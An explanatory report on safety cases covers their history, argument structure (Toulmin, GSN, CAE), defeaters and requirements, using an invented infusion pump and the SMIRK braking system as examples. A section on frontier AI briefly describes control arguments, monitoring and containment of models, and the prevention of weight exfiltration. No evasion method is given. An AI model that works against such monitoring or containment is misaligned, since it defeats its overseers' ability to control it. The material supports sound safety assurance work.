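# Safety case arguments: how they are built and what reviewers can check independently

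## What a safety case is and whom it must convince

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Suppliers of military equipment and companies that run nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and railways write safety cases. Their readers did not build the system but have to decide whether it may operate. Since 2024, researchers and companies have been adapting the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

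A widely quoted definition comes from Def Stan 00-056, a UK Ministry of Defence standard, and also appears in ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the ministry's guidance for staff who buy and manage equipment. It defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". An argument may meet only some of these criteria, for example by being valid but too long for anyone to follow, or persuasive but wrong. The ministry also distinguishes the safety case, which is all the analyses, records and reasoning, from the safety case report, which summarises it at a milestone. Under the guidance, reviewers sign only the report, and nobody can approve the body of evidence itself.

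A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a tank of flammable gas. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place and that someone decides to accept. A risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, when any further reduction would take resources far out of proportion to the safety gained.

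### The working assumptions

Whoever creates a hazard bears the burden of proof, so the regulator does not have to show that a facility is dangerous. *Exploring the Role and Content of the Safety Case* (Conlin, Brabazon and Lee, 2003) describes how this works in British industry. The dutyholder, the organisation legally responsible for a facility, has to find ways of operating safely and then supply at least the information that others need to reach a decision.

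Reviewers assume that a system is unsafe unless convincing arguments show otherwise, so a gap in the evidence counts against the developer (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*). A safety case can also validly conclude that a system is "not safe enough", according to ASEMS Online, but the report must then identify the shortfall. The Duty Holder, the person accountable for operating the equipment, may still decide to use it, for instance out of military necessity, but must put the reasons in writing.

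The argument also holds only for a stated use and setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched what this might mean for an imaginary AI model that anyone with a free account can reach through a programming interface, while an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The sketch allows for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software. If the model improves more than that, the developer must prepare a new case. Older industries have similar triggers. The ASEMS Online list includes structural modifications, a new operating environment, use beyond the original design life, and anything learned from an accident.

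### How it differs from a checklist, a test report, a risk assessment and a proof

A safety case has to reach a conclusion about outcomes. A completed checklist is not enough, because an auditor can tick every item without asking whether the items make the system safe. Buhl and colleagues treat "the system design adheres to safety standards" as a statement about a product and "the system was tested with the latest techniques" as one about a process. Either might support a safety case, but neither can be its conclusion. Conlin and colleagues made the same point about management systems, arguing that a company persuades a reader more by explaining why its procedures suit its site than by announcing a procedure for every hazard.

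A safety case must explain why test results are relevant and why they are enough, whereas a test report only has to record them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses aircraft as an example. Engineers trust an aircraft partly because it didn't crash during tests, but also because of the decisions they made throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm. Catastrophes are rare in any case, so a clean record is weak evidence that the controls work.

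A safety case is more easily confused with a risk assessment, because most safety cases contain one. Conlin and colleagues complained that the risk assessment in British safety reports contained nearly all of the argument, while the other sections were merely descriptive. They also thought that such assessments started at too low a level. An oil refinery's operators might analyse how its equipment could fail without asking why they had chosen a process that needs hydrofluoric acid. The usual technique is to break a system into components and work out which combinations of failures would make the whole system fail. This suits hardware much better than it suits an organisation, which a safety case also has to cover.

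British regulations ask for a "demonstration" of safety, which Conlin and colleagues read as a reasoned explanation, since safety science cannot deliver scientific proof. They suggested that regulators might specify how much certainty they want, as courts do, with options including "beyond a reasonable doubt" and "on a balance of probabilities". In ASEMS Online's order of preference, deductive arguments, whose conclusions are already implicit in the evidence, come first. Inductive arguments, which extrapolate beyond the evidence, come next, and arguments that need expert testimony or an appeal to custom come last. Claims about how a system will behave in future service nearly always extrapolate, so a complete case will contain some of the weaker kinds of argument and will not be a mathematical proof. Accepting these arguments requires judgement, meaning a conclusion that an expert reaches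 and that no agreed procedure fully determines.

### Setting goals or prescribing measures

Prescriptive regulation specifies the measures a company must take, such as fitting a particular valve or keeping a set distance. Under goal-setting regulation, the company must achieve a stated result but chooses how to do so and must defend its choice. Safety cases are part of the goal-setting approach, though most regimes combine the two. In the British nuclear regime that Conlin and colleagues described, some licence conditions impose specific duties, while others require the operator to devise "adequate arrangements". Assessors use a published set of principles as a benchmark, but these principles do not dictate what the safety case contains.

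Rules are easier for a reviewer to check than goals, because anyone can see whether a required valve is there, while a goal leaves the reviewer to decide whether the chosen measures are good enough. But a rule covers only the hazards its writer foresaw. A goal can cover others, and this is much of its appeal for AI, where the technology changes quickly and the developers hold most of the expertise.

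Researchers disagree about how far AI oversight should move back towards fixed rules. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) recommended turning safety cases into "hard standards" where appropriate, because these are more objective and make it easier to hold companies to account. Feakins and colleagues objected that hard standards are static, and that turning a safety case into one removes the flexibility that justified it. The two positions may differ less in practice, since British defence projects already have to meet absolute legal requirements alongside ALARP.

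Someone also has to set the goal by deciding how much risk is acceptable. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues defined unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Clymer and colleagues gave 0.1% as an example of an acceptable ceiling on the probability of catastrophe during a deployment, and thousands of deaths as one example of a catastrophe. For a one-year deployment, the two limits differ by a factor of ten thousand. Both teams offered their numbers as illustrations rather than policy proposals, but a model could meet the looser limit and still far exceed the stricter one.

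### The parties

The developer writes the safety case, or is at least accountable for it. In British defence, a contractor often drafts the document while the ministry's project team owns it, and ASEMS Online warns contractors against working in isolation. They need domain experts, specialists in the field where the system will operate, whose knowledge determines what the system must do to be safe. Early in a project, much of the argument rests on untested assumptions, and the guidance asks experts with direct knowledge of the subject to review them well before the report appears. An official who rejects specialist advice must record a justification with evidence, and if the same safety concern keeps recurring, someone more senior must endorse the decision to discount it. Later reviewers can therefore see where the experts and the project team disagreed.

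An independent assessor who did not help write the safety case examines it. In British defence this is the Independent Safety Auditor, whose observations go into the report. The ministry defines what each kind of signature on the report means. Someone who "agrees" the report accepts that, as far as they know, it fairly represents the situation. Someone who "endorses" it asserts that it meets policy and good practice, and someone who "authorises" it accepts responsibility. Signatories can do any of these without claiming to have checked the evidence personally.

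Conlin and colleagues describe two jobs for the regulator, validation and verification. Validation means judging whether the argument is complete and strong enough to support its conclusion, and a capable reader can do much of it at a desk. Verification means checking the data and confirming that what the document describes actually happens, which requires access to records and sites. A regulator also needs sanctions, which for the British defence regulator range from issuing a corrective action report to withdrawing the approvals needed to operate. The project remains responsible for safety even with the regulator's approval.

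Members of the public may bear the risk but usually see the least of the safety case. ASEMS Online says that unclassified safety documents should in general be open to inspection by other government departments, regulators and "authorised public representatives", a list that does not include the general public.

### From Windscale to frontier AI

British safety regulation developed in response to accidents. After a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, Parliament introduced licensing for nuclear sites. Feakins and colleagues date the first formal use of safety cases, in the nuclear industry, to 1965, while the regulations listed by Conlin and colleagues start with nuclear rules from 1971. An explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people in 1974, and rules for major industrial hazards followed in 1984. The fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, and offshore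 safety case regulations followed in 1992, then railway regulations in 1994. According to Buhl and colleagues, the accidents in these industries discredited an approach in which companies followed design rules without examining the safety of their systems as a whole.

Safety cases are widely used, but it is hard to establish whether they prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. Critics, including the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, argue that safety cases can create false assurance.

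Clymer and colleagues published one of the first detailed proposals for frontier AI in March 2024. Under their method a developer defines everything it plans to deploy, including the surrounding software and staff, and names the outcomes it must prevent, such as a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leaving the company's servers. It justifies its assumptions about the setting, divides the whole into subsystems, and assesses each subsystem alone and then in combination. They sorted the possible arguments into four kinds:

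- Inability: the AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Control: it could not do so given the restrictions and monitoring around it.
- Trustworthiness: it could, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge it safe.

They expected developers to move down this list as models grew more capable. They gave none of the building-block arguments top ratings on all three criteria of practicality, strength and ability to scale to very powerful systems.

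Later that year, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI focused on how companies and governments might use safety cases. AI developers already had safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies that name dangerous capabilities and set thresholds for action. A safety case covers one system. In it, the developer must show that it followed its framework and justify the framework itself by explaining why a model below the thresholds is safe enough to release.

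The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, made safety cases a research agenda in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks. Anthropic now publishes risk reports, which are similar in form. Feakins and colleagues think that much of this work uses the name but omits part of the method. Established safety cases begin with the first design decisions and continue until the system is retired, whereas the AI versions mostly justify a finished model at deployment. The criticism has merit, since Clymer and colleagues said they focused on deployment decisions, though they added that their framework could be adapted to training.

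### Where adoption stands

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed, which makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

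*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's review rules for training runs. The documentation covers training against misaligned behaviour, containment of the model, and live monitoring. If staff fail to acknowledge a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. Another staff member looks for flaws in the argument and separately assesses the risk in a dissenting report, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

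The dissenting report resembles the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues had recommended, in which a second team argues that the system is dangerous. But Clymer and colleagues wanted third-party experts to write it and suggested that regulators pay for it, while OpenAI's dissenter and the people with veto power all work for OpenAI. The rule that auditors must get enough access to verify the documentation is more useful to an outside reviewer, if the auditors come from outside the company.

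British law does not yet require any of this. On 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It identified ten gaps, including the lack of defined acceptable risks, independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release, and powers to halt deployment. The AI Security Institute tests models, but it is not a regulator and depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. If an AI company writes a safety case in Britain today, no regulator there has the power to reject it and stop the release.

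## How claims, evidence and warrants fit together

Safety cases are usually too large for anyone to take in at once, so authors build them from small steps that a reviewer can examine one at a time. The form of each step comes largely from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who proposed a general model of argument in the 1950s. Toulmin thought that formal logic dealt only with certainty and neglected the qualified reasoning that people use every day. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, repeats one of his examples: scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics and Peterson is a Swede, so Peterson is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic. ("Assurance case" is the wider term for an argument of this kind about safety, security or some other property.)

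### Toulmin's six elements

Imagine a hospital infusion pump that delivers a strong painkiller into a patient's vein. The pump is invented, and so are all its figures. Clinicians have set its maximum rate at 10 millilitres an hour, because a faster flow could cause a harmful overdose. The manufacturer has to show that the pump obeys this limit even when a nurse types in a higher rate. In the terms that Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, sets out for safety engineers, the argument has these elements:

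- Claim, the conclusion: the pump never runs faster than 10 millilitres an hour, whatever rate a nurse types.
- Data, the facts that support the claim: testers typed in every rate the keypad accepts, and the pump never exceeded the limit.
- Warrant, the reason why the data support the claim: a pump that obeys the limit for every entry on a test bench will also obey it on a ward.
- Backing, the support for the warrant: the pumps on the ward have the same motor and software as the pumps on the bench.
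- Qualifier, the strength of the conclusion: "almost certainly".
- Rebuttal, the exceptions: unless someone has since changed the software.

The engineers who developed safety cases borrowed from Toulmin because they knew they could never foresee everything that might affect a system's safety. They changed his model by chaining the steps together, so that the claim of one step serves as data for the step above it, and by mostly dropping the qualifier. Rushby considers dropping the qualifier a mistake unless every step in the case is conclusive. It also makes a reviewer's job harder, because the reviewer can't tell whether the authors think their subclaims prove the claim or merely suggest it.

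There is little evidence that Toulmin's scheme helps people judge arguments. Rushby describes an experiment in which Adelman and colleagues asked people to use the scheme to assess the arguments in two made-up magazine articles. The results were inconclusive, although magazine articles are very different from engineering documents.

### Two notations

Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. Engineers and academics from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintain its current definition, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A GSN diagram has a goal at the top, drawn as a rectangle. A goal is a claim, so its text must be a full sentence that can be true or false. Further goals sit beneath it. Between the upper and lower goals, the author may draw a parallelogram containing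 a strategy, which briefly describes how the lower goals support the upper one, for example by dealing with each hazard in turn. Circles at the bottom contain solutions, which are references to evidence such as a test report.

The other shapes show the conditions under which the argument holds. A context box defines a term or the scope of a claim. An oval marked "A" contains an assumption, which is deliberately left unsupported, and an oval marked "J" contains a justification for a goal or strategy. Solid-headed arrows run from each goal to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows run to context, assumptions and justifications. No goal may support itself, even indirectly. An assumption applies to the whole argument below it, so a reviewer who finds a false one has to reconsider everything beneath it.

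Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) comes from the British consultancy Adelard and has only the three elements in its name. In *The future of goal-based assurance cases* (2004), Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra explained that the "argument" linking evidence to a claim combines Toulmin's warrant and backing. They distinguished arguments that apply fixed rules to reach a true-or-false answer, such as an exhaustive test, from statistical arguments about failure rates and qualitative arguments that rely on indirect signs, such as staff skills. Other things being equal, they preferred these kinds of argument in that order.

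CAE's developers later identified five standard steps. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends them because a free choice of steps bewilders people writing safety cases. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, substitution replaces it with a claim about something equivalent, concretion makes a vague claim precise, calculation computes one value from others, and evidence incorporation connects a claim directly to evidence.

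CAE and GSN differ mostly in emphasis. According to Rushby, CAE users write more about why each step is justified, while GSN users concentrate on the structure of the whole argument. The warrant is therefore easier to leave out in GSN, where an author may draw an arrow from one goal to another without a strategy or justification. The working group cautions that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true.

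In GSN, a small safety case for the invented pump might have seven nodes:

| Node | GSN element | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Goal | The pump is acceptably safe against harmful overdose when nurses use it on adult wards. |
| Clinical limit | Context | Clinicians have set a maximum of 10 millilitres an hour for this drug at its standard strength. |
| Hazard list | Goal | Mistyped rates and free flow are the only overdose hazards. |
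| Rate limiter | Goal | The pump never runs faster than 10 millilitres an hour, whatever rate a nurse types. |
| Clamp | Goal | When a nurse opens the pump's door, a clamp stops the flow, failing at most once in 10,000 openings. |
| Hazard analysis | Solution | Record of meetings where nurses, pharmacists and engineers looked for ways the pump could cause an overdose |
| Test report | Solution | Results for every rate the keypad accepts, and for 20,000 door openings with one clamp failure |

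The clamp is meant to prevent free flow, in which gravity empties the bag of medicine into the patient. The claims about the hazard list, the rate limiter and the clamp together support the top claim. The hazard analysis is evidence for the first of these claims, and the test report is evidence for the other two. The clinicians' maximum is a system safety requirement that the engineers take as given.

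### Deductive and inductive steps

A safety case can mix deductive and inductive steps. True subclaims guarantee the claim in a deductive step, but only make it more likely in an inductive one. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues observed in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011) that inductive steps dominate most safety cases. The arrows in a GSN diagram do not show which kind a step is.

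The pump's top claim rests on an inductive step, so it could be false even if the hazard list is complete and the limiter and the clamp work exactly as claimed. A nurse could type 9 instead of 0.9, and the limiter would allow it, although 9 millilitres an hour might harm a frail patient. One clamp failure in 10,000 openings might also be too many.

Rushby proposes making every step from subclaims to a higher claim deductive, and confining doubt to the steps where evidence supports a claim. If a step mixes evidence with subclaims, the author first inserts a new subclaim directly above the evidence to keep the two separate. Reviewers then use logic to check the deductive steps and weigh the evidence in the others. The evidential steps have to remain inductive because people must use several imperfect observations to infer something they can't observe directly, such as the correctness of software.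 Once the combined evidence passes some threshold, reviewers treat the claim as settled and use it in the steps above.

His main argument is about the size of the gap in an inductive step. Suppose that subclaims p₁ to pₙ suggest a claim c without guaranteeing it. Unless the reasoning is simply wrong, there must be some missing claim a that would close the gap:

a and p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ together imply c.

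Rushby sees no good reason to leave the step inductive. If the safety case's writers know what the missing premise a is, they should add it to the argument, and if they don't, they cannot estimate how much doubt its absence creates.

The second half of that argument seems too strong. An engineer might know from past projects that one hazard analysis in twenty missed something important, without knowing what the latest one has missed. But Rushby's approach can use this kind of knowledge too. In the slides *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby turns the worry about missing hazards into an explicit claim that the analysis found them all. The evidence for that claim is the method, how diligently people applied it, and how well it has worked before, which reviewers can weigh like any other evidence.

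Two additional claims would make the pump's top step deductive. One is that no adult on these wards would come to harm at or below 10 millilitres an hour, and the other is that one clamp failure in 10,000 openings is an acceptable risk. Writing these claims down saves a reviewer from having to discover them, though it doesn't make either more likely to be true. The first looks doubtful, and the reviewer can ask the clinicians straight away whether it holds for frail patients.

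Rushby cites a study in which Greenwell and colleagues examined three published assurance cases and found fallacies in all of them. Different reviewers found different errors, so a single careful reader would probably have missed some. Reviewers may therefore need the help of a deductive step, which gives each of them the same narrow question of whether the claim could be false while all the subclaims are true.

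One objection Rushby considers is that deductive arguments are hard to construct. He replies that safety may really be that hard to establish, and that authors can make the task easier by choosing their subclaims well, as mathematicians do with lemmas. Another objection is that subclaims strong enough to guarantee the conclusion may have only weak evidence behind them. In that case, he thinks, the engineers should change the design.

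A more philosophical objection is that even scientific laws have exceptions that nobody can list in full. A metal bar expands in proportion to its temperature, but not if it is encased in concrete or someone is hammering one end flat. By this standard, every step about the physical world is inductive. Rushby accepts that nobody can exclude unknown exceptions, and calls it "hubris" to write as if one could. He still prefers the deductive form, because authors who commit to a definite list of conditions give reviewers something specific to challenge.

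In 2015 Rushby called his proposal radical and did not know whether it would work in practice. Five years later, he and Bloomfield asked for reasoning "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". If safety case authors cannot close a gap during development, they can insert a placeholder claim that something is missing, which stays visible until someone replaces it. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) treats logical soundness as one of four perspectives for assessing a case.

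### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if correct, invalidates a claim or a warrant. Rushby compares defeaters to hazards because a defeater is a way an argument can go wrong, and he recommends searching for defeaters as systematically as for hazards.

Rebutting defeaters give a reason to think that a claim is false. Suppose a safety case claims that mistyped rates and free flow are the only overdose hazards, and a pharmacist points out that the hospital also stocks the painkiller in double-strength bags. At 10 millilitres an hour, such a bag would deliver twice as much of the drug as the clinicians intended to allow. The manufacturer would do better to change the pump, perhaps by adding a scanner that reads the label, than to limit its safety case to standard-strength bags, because a nurse could still hang a double-strength one.

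An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the warrant, and it leaves open whether the claim is true. If the testers used an older version of the pump's software, the rate limiter may still work, but the test report no longer gives much reason to believe it does. The manufacturer can repeat the tests on the current version or explain why the software changes could not affect the limiter.

Authors classify defeaters differently. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes a third type, undermining defeaters, which are reasons to think the evidence itself is unreliable. Bloomfield and Rushby count inadequate evidence as a form of undercutting. A reviewer needs to identify exactly which part of the argument is in doubt. The GSN working group warns that people often challenge sound evidence when the fault lies in how it is used.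 In GSN, a dashed arrow connects a challenge to its target, and a cross marks whatever the challenge has defeated.

New information can defeat a defeater. Hawkins gives the example of an insulin pump that users might modify so that it no longer matches its design document. The developers answer this challenge with tests showing that nobody can tamper with the pump. Another challenge succeeds because earlier pumps have caused allergic reactions to their materials, and the list of hazards does not include this. The developers add the hazard and a new claim about controlling it. Hawkins recommends recording even the challenges that failed, in a separate view so that they do not clutter the main argument.

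*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete until its authors have either refuted each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. This rule can only apply to defeaters that someone has thought of. One way to find more is to have a different team build a countercase against the system, much like the risk case that Clymer and colleagues recommended for AI. Bloomfield and Rushby note that this team has the easier task because it needs only one strong defeater. Some engineers go further and organise the whole safety case around doubts. In eliminative argumentation, authors support the top claim by refuting all the reasons why it could be false. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) discusses this method.

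In *Defeater Cards* (2026), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and concluded that engineers handle defeaters ad hoc and describe them inconsistently. They propose a standard card with 16 criteria, including who raised the doubt, what expertise they had and, if it was dismissed, why. They have tried the cards on two example systems but have not yet studied how other people use them. The reason for dismissal is probably the most valuable entry for an outside reviewer. If a safety case for the pump never mentions double-strength bags, readers cannot tell whether its writers had a good answer or never considered the problem.

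### The separate confidence argument

Engineers also disagree about where to put the reasons for trusting the evidence. Hawkins and colleagues complained that most safety cases mixed the argument for how the system controls its hazards with the argument for believing it. Safety case writers included anything that might bear on safety, often "just in case". The resulting arguments were long and rambling, and nobody noticed when important steps were missing.

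Their remedy was to write two linked arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system that play a direct role in preventing a hazard from causing harm. Everything else goes into a confidence argument. For the pump, the claim that the clamp stops the flow belongs in the safety argument, while the testers' training and the accuracy of their instruments go in the confidence argument.

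A small black square on a GSN arrow marks an assurance claim point, where part of the confidence argument attaches. These points can appear where subclaims or evidence support a claim, or where the argument relies on context such as a hazard list. At each point, the safety case writers give grounds for believing the connection, identify the remaining gaps in their knowledge, and explain why those gaps are tolerable. For evidence, they must show that it is both trustworthy and appropriate to the claim. Hawkins and colleagues found trustworthiness generally easier to argue.

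They worked through their own example, an insulin pump, and asked among other things whether a commercial word processor might have corrupted the design document. They accepted this risk because nobody had reported such faults and because tests of the finished pump would reveal an error in the document. An author could keep raising doubts like this indefinitely. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that a large safety case may be unable to cover every connection, and suggest starting with the arguments that account for the most risk reduction.

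Bishop and colleagues had already proposed separating claims about the system from claims about the quality of the safety case. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) argues that if authors justify every step and support every premise, confidence in the conclusion follows without a separate argument. Rushby accepts that the split makes a case easier to read, but objects that it provides no method for working out how much the confidence material adds. This criticism is fair, since Hawkins and colleagues leave it to experts to decide which gaps matter. Their evidence for the benefits is also limited to what they call preliminary experience. On any of these views, a reviewer needs to know why the pump's test report deserves trust, and the disagreement is mainly about where to record the reasons.

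### Where judgement enters

The pump's safety case depends on judgement in four places, however well its authors lay out the argument.

A reviewer can confirm from the record that the hazard analysis meetings took place, that a pharmacist attended, and that the group followed a recognised method. None of this proves that the group found every hazard, as the double-strength bags showed. The reviewer still has to judge whether people with this expertise, using this method, would probably have noticed any important hazard.

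Reviewers can also dispute whether the evidence is relevant to the claim. If the testers used new clamps, their results may be weak evidence about clamps that have been on a ward for three years. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) tells authors to justify any difference between the conditions in which the evidence was produced and the conditions in the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. In their example, engineers have checked a test oracle, the means of deciding whether a test result is correct, against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, the check would have given the same result whether or not the oracle is sound for the new version, so it does not support the claim. They find that rough answers such as "low" or "high" are usually enough,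 but even these require knowledge of how the system works.

Relevant evidence may still be insufficient. The pump's clamp failed once in a test of 20,000 openings, half the rate the safety case allows. But a clamp that fails on average once in 5,000 openings, twice the permitted rate, would have about a 9% chance of failing no more than once in a test of this length. More tests would reduce that chance but not eliminate it. Hawkins and colleagues advise authors to compare the cost of closing a gap with the risk of leaving it open. They rely on experts to estimate how likely the claim is to be false and how much that would weaken the argument.

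Finally, someone has to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. If a hospital's nurses open pump doors 100 times a day, a failure rate of one in 10,000 means three or four clamp failures a year. Most might be harmless, because the nurse beside the pump can close the tube by hand. Engineers can estimate how often a patient would be hurt, and clinicians can say how badly. Whether the hospital should accept those injuries in return for better pain relief is a value judgment that more testing of the clamp would not settle.

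## Where system safety requirements come from and what the argument takes from them

A system safety requirement specifies what the whole system must do, or never do, to keep a hazard's risk acceptable. Most safety cases start from requirements like this without defending them. The infusion pump's engineers, for example, took its maximum rate from clinicians and didn't have to justify it. Because other people have usually set the requirement before anyone writes the argument, a reviewer who wants to know what the argument establishes also has to ask how they set it.

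### From a hazard to a requirement

Safety engineers start by identifying hazards. They describe the system and its setting, then ask domain experts how it could hurt someone. If the system looks for cancer in X-ray images, a radiologist can explain what happens to a patient whose tumour it misses, and to a healthy patient it sends for a biopsy. The engineers then trace each harm back to the failures that could cause it. They should remove a hazard altogether where they can, which Feakins and colleagues call the first line of defence.

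The engineers then assess the risk of each remaining hazard. Domain experts are usually the better judges of severity, while engineers estimate probability from failure records, tests and models. In the car industry, they also consider controllability, meaning whether the driver could still prevent the harm.

Somebody then has to set a target. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, list three possible sources: the performance of an existing system, a published standard, or the views of stakeholders such as domain experts and users. Older industries have numerical targets, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, cite two examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in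 a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as "broadly acceptable". A reviewer can look up targets like these. A target based on expert opinion may have scientific or legal grounds, or it may rest on personal experience, which is much harder for an outsider to examine.

The system safety requirement states the hazard and the target for the whole system. Systems engineers allocate it by deciding how much each component must contribute to meeting it. The requirement on a machine learning component can be less strict if a conventional sensor backs it up, or if a clinician independently looks at every X-ray. Human factors specialists should help with this allocation, because people who are supposed to check a machine's output often come to trust it too much.

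In the last step, machine learning developers and domain experts turn the allocated requirement into something they can measure. They can't measure risk directly on a neural network, so they choose stand-ins, such as the share of tumours it detects. Choosing well takes knowledge of the field, because some errors are more dangerous than others. A car that reads a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is more dangerous than one that reads it as 30 mph, but a simple accuracy score counts both errors equally. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection*, give the example of a car that must recognise every stop sign in time to stop comfortably. They consider it hard to turn this into requirements for accuracy or training data, and say that people rarely explain the step in a way that readers could trace back to the original requirement.

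This translation matters more when software replaces a person. Drivers and doctors interpret vague limits on risk as they go along, and society holds them accountable for the result. Hawkins and colleagues point out that once a machine takes over the task, its designers have to do much of that interpreting in advance.

### How requirements enter an AMLAS safety case

AMLAS is the University of York's guidance on safety cases for machine learning components. It has six stages, from defining the scope to deploying the model, and each ends with a piece of argument in Goal Structuring Notation. It mainly covers models that developers train on labelled examples before deployment, although *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends the approach to reinforcement learning.

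AMLAS gives every document a letter. These matter most for requirements:

- A: the system safety requirements, which domain experts write or engineers derive from regulations.
- B, C and D: descriptions of the operating environment, the system and the machine learning component.
- E: the safety requirements allocated to the component.
- H: the machine learning safety requirements, in measurable terms.
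- J: the results of checking H against the intent of E.

System safety requirements come from outside the AMLAS process. Engineers first combine them with descriptions of the system, its operating environment and the machine learning component to produce safety requirements for that component. These don't yet include machine learning metrics. For example, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify the pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions. In the second stage, developers turn these into machine learning safety requirements. The requirement about position might become a rule that the box the model draws around each pedestrian can be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. Domain experts then review the machine learning safety requirements, or developers simulate a system that meets them and check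 whether it behaves safely.

Artefact A is treated differently. The argument template includes an assumption, labelled A1.1, that the allocated safety requirements are correct. Hawkins and colleagues explain that the wider system's safety process is responsible for showing this, and that the wider system's safety case should contain the full argument. This division of labour is sensible because the people who train a pedestrian detector are not the right people to decide how safe a car must be. But a reviewer who receives only the component's safety case will not see the argument for the assumption.

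### One requirement in SMIRK

SMIRK is an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians with a radar and a camera. It exists only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, its data and a complete safety case for its machine learning component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They believe this was the first full use of AMLAS by anyone other than its developers. They kept the conditions as easy as possible: a rural single-lane road on a clear day, a maximum speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian.

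SMIRK has one system safety requirement, which is to begin emergency braking if and only if the car is about to hit a pedestrian. At a workshop, representatives of all the organisations in the project identified two ways the component could contribute to harm. It could miss a pedestrian, which would probably be fatal, although the driver might still brake. Or it could brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which they called ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance of counteracting it.

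The team wrote one machine learning requirement for the "if" in the system requirement, which deals with missed pedestrians, and another for the "only if", which deals with ghost braking. Under the first, the component must recognise any pedestrian found by the radar whom the car would hit in less than four seconds. Under the other, it must reject objects that do not resemble its training data. A second neural network, part of what the team calls a safety cage, rejects these objects. The four-second limit came from an earlier braking system, and the team checked it by calculating braking distances at different speeds.

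The team then set six performance targets. Engineers who had not helped to develop the model tested it on 208,884 simulated images that had played no part in its training. Their results for four of the targets were:

| Target | Limit | Model alone | Model with safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians recognised within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
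| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The other two targets concern position and speed. The component had to place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position, and its largest error was 12.8 centimetres. It also had to process at least ten images a second, and the slowest image took about a twentieth of a second.

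The model met the limit on false detections only with the safety cage, but the cage also rejected real people. Within 80 metres, it cut false detections from 330 to 23 and raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 210 to 2,972. The team accepted this trade, but whether it was worthwhile depends on how often each kind of mistake would kill someone on a real road, which image counts don't measure.

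The fourth target has a more basic problem because its test is looser than the written requirement. In 99% of five-image sequences, the component must miss a pedestrian no more than once, so at most 1% of sequences may fail. The test allowed 3%. The complete component failed in 2.3% of sequences, which passes the test but breaks the requirement. Borg and colleagues reported that SMIRK met this target. Because they published both the requirement and the test, anyone can find the mismatch by comparing them.

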